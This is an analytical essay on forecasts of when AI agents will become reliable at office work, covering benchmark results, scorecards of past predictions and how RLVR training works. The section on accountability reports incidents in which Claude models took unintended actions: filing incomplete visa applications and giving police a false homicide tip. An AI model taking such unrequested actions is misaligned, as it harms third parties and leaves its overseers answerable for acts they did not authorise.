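Searching for a specific fact should become reliable early. Wei's example is BrowseComp, a test in which finding an answer may mean looking through hundreds of websites, but checking it against the question is often quick. If an agent is asked whether any supplier makes a certain box from recycled card and it finds one, it can confirm this on the supplier's page. A list of the three best suppliers is harder to check, because no page can show that the agent hasn't missed a better one.

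Agents should become reliable at using software next. A developer can reset a copy of a spreadsheet program thousands of times and have another program compare each finished sheet with the correct one. On the job, though, the agent has no correct sheet to check against, so it may miss a mix-up of units. Greenblatt's very long horizons also apply mostly to work that an agent does through typed commands, without reading a screen.

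Code that runs can still contain errors of judgement. Karpathy describes an agent that built a payment system and matched purchases to customers by email address. Anyone who signed up with one address and paid with another would have lost their credit. Testing with a single address would not have revealed the problem.

Reliable negotiation should come later, although it ends in a price that anyone can read. A real supplier remembers the last attempt, so the agent can't start afresh. The price also doesn't show how much lower the supplier would have gone. Developers can build simulated suppliers for agents to practise on, but the skill must carry over to real ones.

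Writing is hard for a program to grade, although Karpathy thinks a group of AI reviewers could probably do it reasonably well. A manager can check a short email in a minute, so an agent can be useful for drafting emails long before anyone should let it send them unread. A forty-page report takes far longer to check, so an agent that occasionally makes mistakes in one may save little time.

### How soon judgement could catch up

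Forecasters who expect reliable agents by 2028 mostly accept that agents are better at checkable work than at judgement, but think automated research will soon close the gap. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating the current acceleration would put superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR investigated and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

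Greenblatt argues that much AI progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot while people supplied the ideas. But many experiments need expensive training runs, which an agent can't repeat until something works. To use these runs more efficiently than the best human researchers, an agent would need taste at least as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thought in March was at least several years away. METR found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, but this doesn't show which side is right, because both expect rapid progress on such tasks.

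Judgement may also be improving without anyone noticing. A researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, gave 12 models three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two players argue over which digit an image shows by revealing pixels to a judge. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that nearly every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed. But when the researcher scored the attempts against 14 separate requirements, the scores had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so bad that scoring them would have seemed pointless, and the task would have looked impossible to check.

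The same may be true of some work that now looks hard to check. But this experiment already had a correct version, from which the researcher could list the requirements. Nobody can write such a list for a good new research idea, so the result doesn't show that judgement about research ideas is also improving steadily.

### How much valuable work is hard to check

Sceptics of early dates argue that most valuable work is hard to check, so success on easily checked tasks is weak evidence of when agents will take over whole jobs. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that the tasks in METR's suite and most other benchmarks are easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. Hsu (2025) quotes Karpathy's complaint that AI companies build training tasks similar to the benchmarks, which raises scores without necessarily improving much else.

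Even in software, tests miss some of what makes code usable. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that their code often worked but couldn't be used without changes, because of weak tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. Those agents were much weaker than today's, but Greenblatt ran into the same problem with code quality a year later.

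Karpathy answers that people can make almost everything checkable to some extent, but that some things are harder to make checkable than others. A firm could, for example, require suppliers to quote in a standard form, which would turn much of the price comparison into arithmetic, but it would still have to decide how much a reliable supplier is worth. An agent with poor judgement is still valuable when a person can make such decisions in an hour and leave it weeks of work, as Greenblatt did. The person may as well do the job themselves if the decisions come up every few minutes, as they might in a difficult negotiation.

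Some people who forecast much later dates expect a similar order. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by next year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later. This fits the view that checkable work comes first, because games usually make success and failure clear and allow endless fresh attempts.

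## The case that dependable agents need a decade or more

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation far later than Daniel Kokotajlo does, with a median forecast of 2040. In their November debate, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. If those two outcomes are roughly the same, Erdil's forecast implies about a 20% chance of full automation before 2029, roughly as the fast forecasts predict, a 30% chance from then to 2040, and a 50% chance later.

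Erdil's date has also moved. In a 2025 interview, Patel asked why automating all remote work would take another 30 years, or until about 2055. Full automation requires far more of AI than ordering boxes does, so someone who shares Erdil's view could expect dependable agents for ordinary office jobs well before 2040.

### Why Erdil doubts an intelligence explosion

Erdil told Patel that the main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed number of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI gets more out of both, which produces still better AI, until the company has made perhaps ten years' progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Naam (2026) is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence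 explosion"?*.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time. The finding therefore can't show how far the process would go with a fixed amount of computing power.

Progress might stall because some good ideas work only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets could test an idea like that, see no benefit and drop it.

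The obstacles to reliable office agents may not last long if Kokotajlo is right that automated research would soon remove limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data. Erdil's view implies that researchers will have to overcome these obstacles at closer to the usual pace.

### Learning on the job

Patel argued in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that language models can't improve at a job the way a new employee does, who is often little use in the first week but valuable after six months. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for the podcast's post-production. The experience suggested that big companies were neglecting AI because it was hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy.

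Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. When a manager corrects an agent, the correction goes into the text of that session but doesn't change the weights, so the agent starts its next session without it unless the harness has saved a note. By contrast, a human assistant who has ordered boxes forty times has learned, without being taught, that one supplier's "five days" usually means nine, and which of the manager's instructions to take literally.

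The usual reply is that agents can keep written notes. Models can also now read very long inputs, so an agent could read all the firm's correspondence with its suppliers before placing each order, which few human assistants would do.

But notes contain only what someone thought to write down. In *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su, whose group at Ohio State University studies agents that operate software, gives the example of grocery shopping. People know which brands they like and when to buy the cheap version, but listing every preference would be tedious, and they may not know what they want until they see the options. Su doubts that a general-purpose agent can pick up such unwritten know-how without a long period of learning on the job.

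Agents' inability to learn on the job can't explain all their failures, though. GPT-5 failed about half of METR's software tasks that take people two hours, which is too short a time to learn much about a job. Later models can do much longer tasks, still without learning as an employee does, but these tasks don't require knowledge of a particular firm.

Patel now expects AI to match human experts in every field by 2030, but still accepts much of the original argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that anyone who thinks GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". Patel adds that the model can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

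Patel has changed position on how soon developers will close this gap, and now thinks automated researchers could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. They could also work directly on how models learn, because learning can be measured, for instance by how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That seems plausible for games, but a video editor gets slower and vaguer feedback than a game player does, so a model that learns games quickly might still be slow to learn a job.

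### Few records of people at work

Language models learned to write from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable collection of recordings of people using software. Su points out that the internet mostly holds finished products. A model can learn from a research paper, but not from the reading, planning and failed experiments that led to it. Similarly, a finished price comparison may be online, but probably not a recording of someone making it, noticing that one price excludes tax and correcting the column.

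Recordings of one program may also be of limited use for another. A task is called an "issue" in GitHub, a "ticket" in Jira and a "card" in Trello. Some online shops ask customers to log in and enter an address before paying, while others take payment first. Amazon's cloud service alone has hundreds of tools, and professionals typically train for months to earn a certificate in using them. Websites also keep changing, so recordings go out of date.

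Su compares this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make a computer do well on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. In 1966, Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT gave undergraduates a summer project to write a program that could describe the objects in a picture. Programs didn't become good at captioning pictures until the 2010s. Similarly, AI may not learn to use a computer soon, even though office workers find it easy. But computer vision improved quickly once researchers had large collections of labelled pictures and enough computing power, so AI might learn office software just as quickly once developers have the right data.

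Developers can try to create the missing data by recording agents as they practise in copies of office programs. This is an inefficient way to learn, since hours of work may yield only one score. Su also questions whether skills learned in a copy will carry over to real software that differs from it, and whether a model can keep learning this way without losing what it already knew.

Patel offers a different reply, based on a comparison of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in the subject of the text, so Patel expects that automated researchers can do it too. Tom Davidson, on the Forethought podcast, also thinks a shortage of data wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

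Those replies are more convincing for AI research than for office work. Filtering can't recover clicks that nobody recorded, so for software use the argument depends almost entirely on how realistic the practice environments are.

### Slow adoption and the need for someone to answer for mistakes

It may be a long time before even capable agents are allowed to work unsupervised. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, rather than something like a separate species. They don't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

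In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July, Narayanan (2026) draws on studies of how earlier technologies spread. Inventors discover a principle, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage takes time, and a breakthrough in the first doesn't remove the need for the others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A speaker at Stanford in May also expected AI's effects to unfold "gradually over decades", according to the talk's abstract on SUpost (2026).

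Some of the delay comes from the need for accountability. If an agent orders ten thousand boxes of the wrong size, the manager has to answer for it. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, lists some unintended actions that Anthropic found its Claude models had taken during tests and internal use. They included submitting incomplete visa applications on a US government website and giving Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. A firm that reads about such incidents will probably want someone to approve whatever an agent sends.

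But approval takes time. The same digest describes an October Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. The study found that human review had "absorbed" the efficiency gains. The agents produced more code, but no more finished software. An agent can save much time only if people trust it enough to skip most of the checking.

In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the loosely defined work in between, such as deciding what needs doing next, because of "unknown unknowns". A firm can't test an agent for mistakes that the firm hasn't thought of.

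Usage figures suggest that AI adoption is still far from complete. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) that Microsoft found 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and averaged 16.2% across the global South. Andrej Karpathy guesses that only about 20 million people use the leading models for complex projects. But low use is weak evidence about reliability, because many people who don't use AI have never tried it.

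Patel (2025), who was still sceptical of early dates at the time, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that blaming slow adoption is "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities employers need. He argued that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly, and that a truly human-like AI should do so even faster because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes.

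The comparison with immigrants leaves out accountability. A firm can check an immigrant's references, and the worker bears some of the blame for a serious mistake. An agent can't take responsibility in that way, so a cautious firm might keep checking its work even if the agent made no more mistakes than a person. Still, firms that let agents work alone would gain an advantage, which would give their competitors a reason to follow. Caution might therefore delay adoption by years in hospitals or banks, but by much less in a small business ordering boxes.

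Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to improving itself. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

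### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

In October 2025, Karpathy said that the so-called year of agents would really be a decade. According to Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy meant agents that were something like an employee or an intern. By that standard, Karpathy said, agents "just don't work", because they were poor at using computers and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He thought fixing all their problems would take about ten years. Willison agreed that agents able to replace people weren't arriving in 2025, but added that very good coding agents already existed.

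Karpathy also had a more general reason to expect slow progress, which he called the "march of nines". Imnimo, in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, quotes his explanation that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla, where he led work on AI, got through two or three nines in about five years.

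That works out at 20 to 30 months for each nine, or each tenfold cut in the failure rate. At Tesla's pace, an agent that now succeeds 80% of the time would reach 98% in about two years, since its failure rate would fall from 20% to 2%. Three such cuts, to 99.98%, would take five to seven and a half years. The pace for office agents could be quite different, but the wait depends heavily on how serious a failure would be, since an agent that drafts emails needs far fewer nines than one that makes payments.

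Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within months. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February he described an agent that built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. 凤凰网 reports that he had almost stopped writing code by hand by March and joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May.

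These later remarks don't contradict the ten-year forecast, because they are all about programming and the forecast was about an agent that could do an employee's job. But he made the forecast about two months before coding agents improved far more than he had expected, so it is weak evidence of what he would predict today.

### Where the three positions part

Forecasters in all three camps expect AI to keep improving quickly at tasks with checkable results. Their dates for dependable office agents differ because they disagree about five other things:

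- They draw different lessons from past forecasts. Erdil and Karpathy both underestimated some kinds of progress, but the people who called 2025 the year of agents expected too much.
- Some think reinforcement learning can reach most office work once developers build enough practice environments. Others expect it to stall where nobody can write a good automatic check.
- They judge agents' present ability by different work. A model that solves a famous mathematical problem looks close to replacing experts, and the same model looks much further off to someone who needs a video editor.
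- Reliability may improve along with general ability, or each further cut in the failure rate may take years of separate effort.
- The last disagreement is over whether gains on checkable tasks transfer to subjective ones. In November, METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Kokotajlo expects automated research to close such gaps quickly, while Kapoor and colleagues think the gap is still widening.

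## How earlier forecasts of AI agents turned out

Many predictions about AI agents published since early 2025 gave dates that have now passed. Company executives were the least accurate, expecting agents to run errands and do office work by the end of 2025. People who made predictions about a particular test score or task were more accurate, although AI advanced faster in software and mathematics in 2026 than many of them expected.

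### The year agents were supposed to join the workforce

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The same month, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called agents "the new digital workforce" and said they would create a multitrillion-dollar industry (Fortune, 2025). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

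A year later, the writer Cal Newport concluded that none of this had happened. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released that year, spending fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Coding agents could already handle jobs with many steps, but Newport found no equivalent outside programming, even though the skill had seemed likely to carry over to other work.

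That verdict is a little harsh on Altman, who wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. By September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It is less clear that coding agents changed what companies produced. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, open-source programmers took longer on tasks where they could use AI. Weil's forecast, which was easier to check than Altman's, turned out to be wrong.

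In OpenAI's launch video for Operator, its computer-use agent, an employee asks the agent to order groceries from a handwritten list of five items. The journalist Timothy B. Lee tested it on the same errand with a list of 16 items (*Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, 2025).

Operator included several items that Lee hadn't ticked, read the "(5)" beside bananas as 15 and left out the Cheerios. After Lee corrected the list, Operator found the right local shop but put only 13 of the 16 items in the basket. The second attempt went worse. The site logged Operator out partway through, and Operator then wrongly reported that the shop couldn't deliver some of the items. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions from Lee, who could do the whole job alone in under four minutes. Two rival agents performed worse than Operator.

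This was one person with one shopping list, but the errand was very ordinary. Lee expected developers to fix these faults but still didn't expect such agents to catch on, because ordering through one seemed clumsier than using the website.

### AI 2027's "stumbling agents"

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, two months before Lee's test, described something close to what Lee saw. In it, companies advertise agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. The agents look impressive in selected examples but bungle tasks in practice. Meanwhile, more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. The group later judged this broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it had expected. Parts of the description were easy to predict, since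 Operator was already on sale when the scenario came out.

The group's numerical forecasts were riskier. It predicted that AI agents would score 65% in mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Operator had scored 38%, and a typical skilled person scores about 70%. The group also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems.

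In mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) reported best scores of 45.2% and 75%, and suggested that the whole timeline might be moving at half the predicted speed. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. By autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated the delay at only about a month.

That was generous. The best OSWorld score passed 65% before the end of the year and reached 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But the best SWE-bench score was only 80.9% four months after it was forecast to reach 85%. The OSWorld scores are also hard to compare over time, because the test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July.

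The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by pace. If a measure takes eight months to rise as far as the scenario expected in six, its pace is 75%. In February 2026 the group put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. A plain average of its 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, so the group preferred to average by category.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 70–90%. By then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, so dropping them may account for part of the increase.

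The scenario scored particularly badly on its forecast of how much AI would speed up research on AI software. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of its authors called this measure an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly. The author added that the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up for April 2025, when the scenario starts.

METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the *AI 2027* forecast, which looked much too fast in August, may have been too slow. The scenario had AI speeding up work on algorithms by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project used METR's figures to estimate that AI progress as a whole was running 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help. *AI 2027* attributes about half of progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so an overall rate of 1.7 would mean algorithms were improving 2.4 times as fast (half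 of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7). However, the 1.7 depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Forecasters who expect reliable agents by 2028 can fairly say that their best-known scenario, AI 2027, has held up well so far. But events have mostly tested its forecast up to the end of 2026, which AI 2027 describes as "substantially more grounded than what follows" because it extends existing trends. From 2027, the scenario relies on AI speeding up its own development.

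The group also uses the pace to adjust its dates. In the scenario, the company has an automated coder by January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until March 2028.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI results for 2025, and 421 took part. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

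| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
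| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised the starting scores for programming and mathematics to about 72% and 24%. Those two forecasts therefore predicted less improvement than the table suggests.

Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the AI research benchmarks very slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains, citing Ege Erdil as an example, that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still forecast a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. A correct forecast of a benchmark score is therefore not evidence for an early date over a late one.

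The revenue result was a bigger surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the three companies' total at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. But even if the respondents had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Customers evidently found AI more useful in 2025 than even these optimistic respondents expected. This is evidence against the view that AI improves only on tests, but much of the revenue came from chatbots and other products that don't have to work unsupervised.

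### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, but overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts for the end of that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just under five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours in case a recent acceleration continued.

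Seven weeks later, Cotra judged this forecast much too low. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but the results on individual tasks were more convincing. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It seemed implausible to Cotra that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. METR's January suite has too few long tasks to show how far off the forecast was.

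Cotra also picked two tasks in each of five fields and gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier one by the end of the year and about 20% for the harder one. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored all ten with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Field | Easier task (about 80%) | In August | Harder task (about 20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
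| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or story game | Not done |
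| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference would publish | Ambiguous |

Planning the party involved finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake that fit the budget and the guests' diets. Agents seemed able to do each of these tasks, yet Cotra knew of no documented case of an agent doing the whole job. Fable thought someone had probably managed it without publicising it, while Sol thought it hadn't happened yet, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Cotra added that an agent might manage it if the user spent more time and money on the setup than a child's party is worth.

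The wedding forecast was a much clearer failure. Cotra was confident she would have heard if an AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because there is an obvious market for it. An agent would have to negotiate with caterers and photographers, keep a seating plan up to date and schedule the toasts. A project of that size would expose agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement far more than a party would.

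There is a similar divide within the task of writing a mathematics paper. In the months before August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. But several people told Cotra that agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. This favours the view that agents will become reliable first at work that can be checked, since software can check a proof but a person has to judge the explanation.

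Overall, Cotra felt that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a little ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed about three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. That count doesn't show that the probabilities were far wrong, but AI reached it in seven and a half months rather than twelve, which is evidence of fast progress.

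### Trusted assistants

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, made a bolder forecast for 2026 in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*. Simo said that within a year assistants would run constantly in the background and anticipate people's needs, and people would be able to trust them to make decisions and act on their behalf.

An assistant can run all day without earning the trust Simo predicted, and by late 2026 the evidence suggested that assistants had not earned it, at least for demanding work. In OpenAI's November study, the company's agents finished fewer than half of its own researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, even though those researchers are probably better placed than anyone to get good results from them. At about the same time, Patel complained that GPT-6 couldn't edit a podcast's videos.

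*AI 2027* was more cautious on this point. In its scenario, most people are reluctant at first to let agents buy things without oversight, and small automatic purchases become normal only over the following few years. Some executives were cautious too. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that office work was ten times messier than programming, and that a jump in a model's ability doesn't instantly automate the task.

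### Are forecasters too slow only on checkable work?

Cotra's 2026 results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI on checkable tasks but are about right on practical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a separate panel expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon after the survey closed suggested that these forecasts were much too low, which is consistent with Cotra's results on checkable tasks.

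The 2025 results fit this pattern much less well. Forecasters underestimated progress in hacking and computer use, overestimated it in programming, and were almost exactly right about mathematics. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly everything measured by a test score. If the pattern is real, it may have begun only in 2026, when METR and others also found AI progress accelerating.

There is even less evidence about practical tasks. Executives' forecasts were too fast in 2025 and the survey's respondents greatly underestimated revenue, so the conclusion that forecasts were "about right" rests largely on Cotra's forecasts about a party and a wedding. The party forecast could still prove too fast, because Cotra gave it an 80% chance by 31 December.

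Cotra also chose the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Even the wedding is a familiar kind of event with a date and a list of things to arrange. An office manager's job is less clearly defined, so agents are probably further behind on it than on those tasks.

The best evidence that reliable agents will take a decade or more of work is that the 2025 workforce claims failed and no AI has planned a wedding. Neither fact supports such a long wait by itself, because a prediction that misses a one-year deadline could still come true two years later. OSWorld scores also nearly tripled in the same year that agents were failing to buy groceries.

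### Forecasts that fall due in 2027

Some upcoming deadlines won't show which of the three positions is right. For example, even Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam in 2027, and forecasters with much earlier dates are unlikely to disagree.

Other forecasts are so ambitious that we would learn little from their failure. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, with the rest open or too early to grade. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a term Redwood Research takes to mean a system that could do AI research with virtually no human help. Many people who expect reliable agents by 2028 would not be surprised if no such system existed by early 2027.

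In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs*. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027. Suleyman didn't say how to measure performance, so a company could claim success by citing good benchmark scores.

A better test is *AI 2027*'s prediction for July 2027, 27 months after the scenario begins. In that month, its leading company releases a cheap agent that is hugely useful for remote jobs and better than the company's typical employee. If progress runs at 90% of the scenario's pace, such an agent would arrive in October 2027, and at 70%, in June 2028. If firms still have to check most of what their agents do in mid-2028, the scenario will have been much less accurate about office work than it was about software.

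Forecasts of reliability on software tasks can also be tested, if METR can build tasks long enough to measure it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on past forecasting questions. Success in 2027 would be earlier than both medians, but it would not show whether the same agents could handle tasks that involve dealing with people, such as hiring a caterer.

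An early success would also be much more informative than a failure. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028, and another gives 10%. A reader who starts out trusting the two equally should give the first forecaster a weight of 83% if it happens (0.5 / 0.6) and still 36% if it doesn't (0.5 / 1.4).

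The most useful comparison for 2027 is between automated research and a task like Cotra's example of organising a wedding. If the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year and agents still can't organise a wedding a year later, that would be strong evidence that agents are much worse at using judgement and dealing with people than at work that can be checked.

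## How reinforcement learning on checkable outputs trains agents, and how far it can go

Much of AI's recent progress in software and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks the model's attempts. Forecasts of reliable agents by 2028 depend on this method continuing to work as tasks get longer and messier, unless automated researchers find a better one first. Some sceptics think RLVR is already close to its limits.

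### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants an agent to get better at comparing suppliers' prices. The developer prepares a folder of price lists and works out the correct spreadsheet in advance. The model attempts the task eight times from the same starting point, and the attempts differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. A verifier, here a program, compares each finished spreadsheet with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

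The most common algorithm for the next step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group and gives it an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. Nobody has to rate the answers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts as an improvement on earlier training from human feedback.

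In the basic version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent copies a wrong price and corrects it ten steps later, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. When a model solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain only failures (0.99⁸ = 0.92). Developers therefore measure how often a model solves each task and train mostly on the tasks it solves some of the time.

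Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they ignored groups of attempts that all earned the same reward and permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. This is a sensible way to raise an average score but less suited to making an agent reliable. At a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only successes and are ignored, so the remaining failures rarely affect training. A firm that wants its agent to place orders correctly 99 times in 100 needs to keep training it on tasks it already gets right 90% of the time, which this recipe would drop.

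### From mathematics to agents

Researchers introduced GRPO in 2024, and a paper on Tülu 3, an open training recipe, introduced the name RLVR the same year. In 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed that GRPO could lead a model to question its own reasoning without being taught to, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, after training it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. By July 2026, reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps was the standard way to train strong agents, according to *SearchEyes* (2026), which lists Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples.

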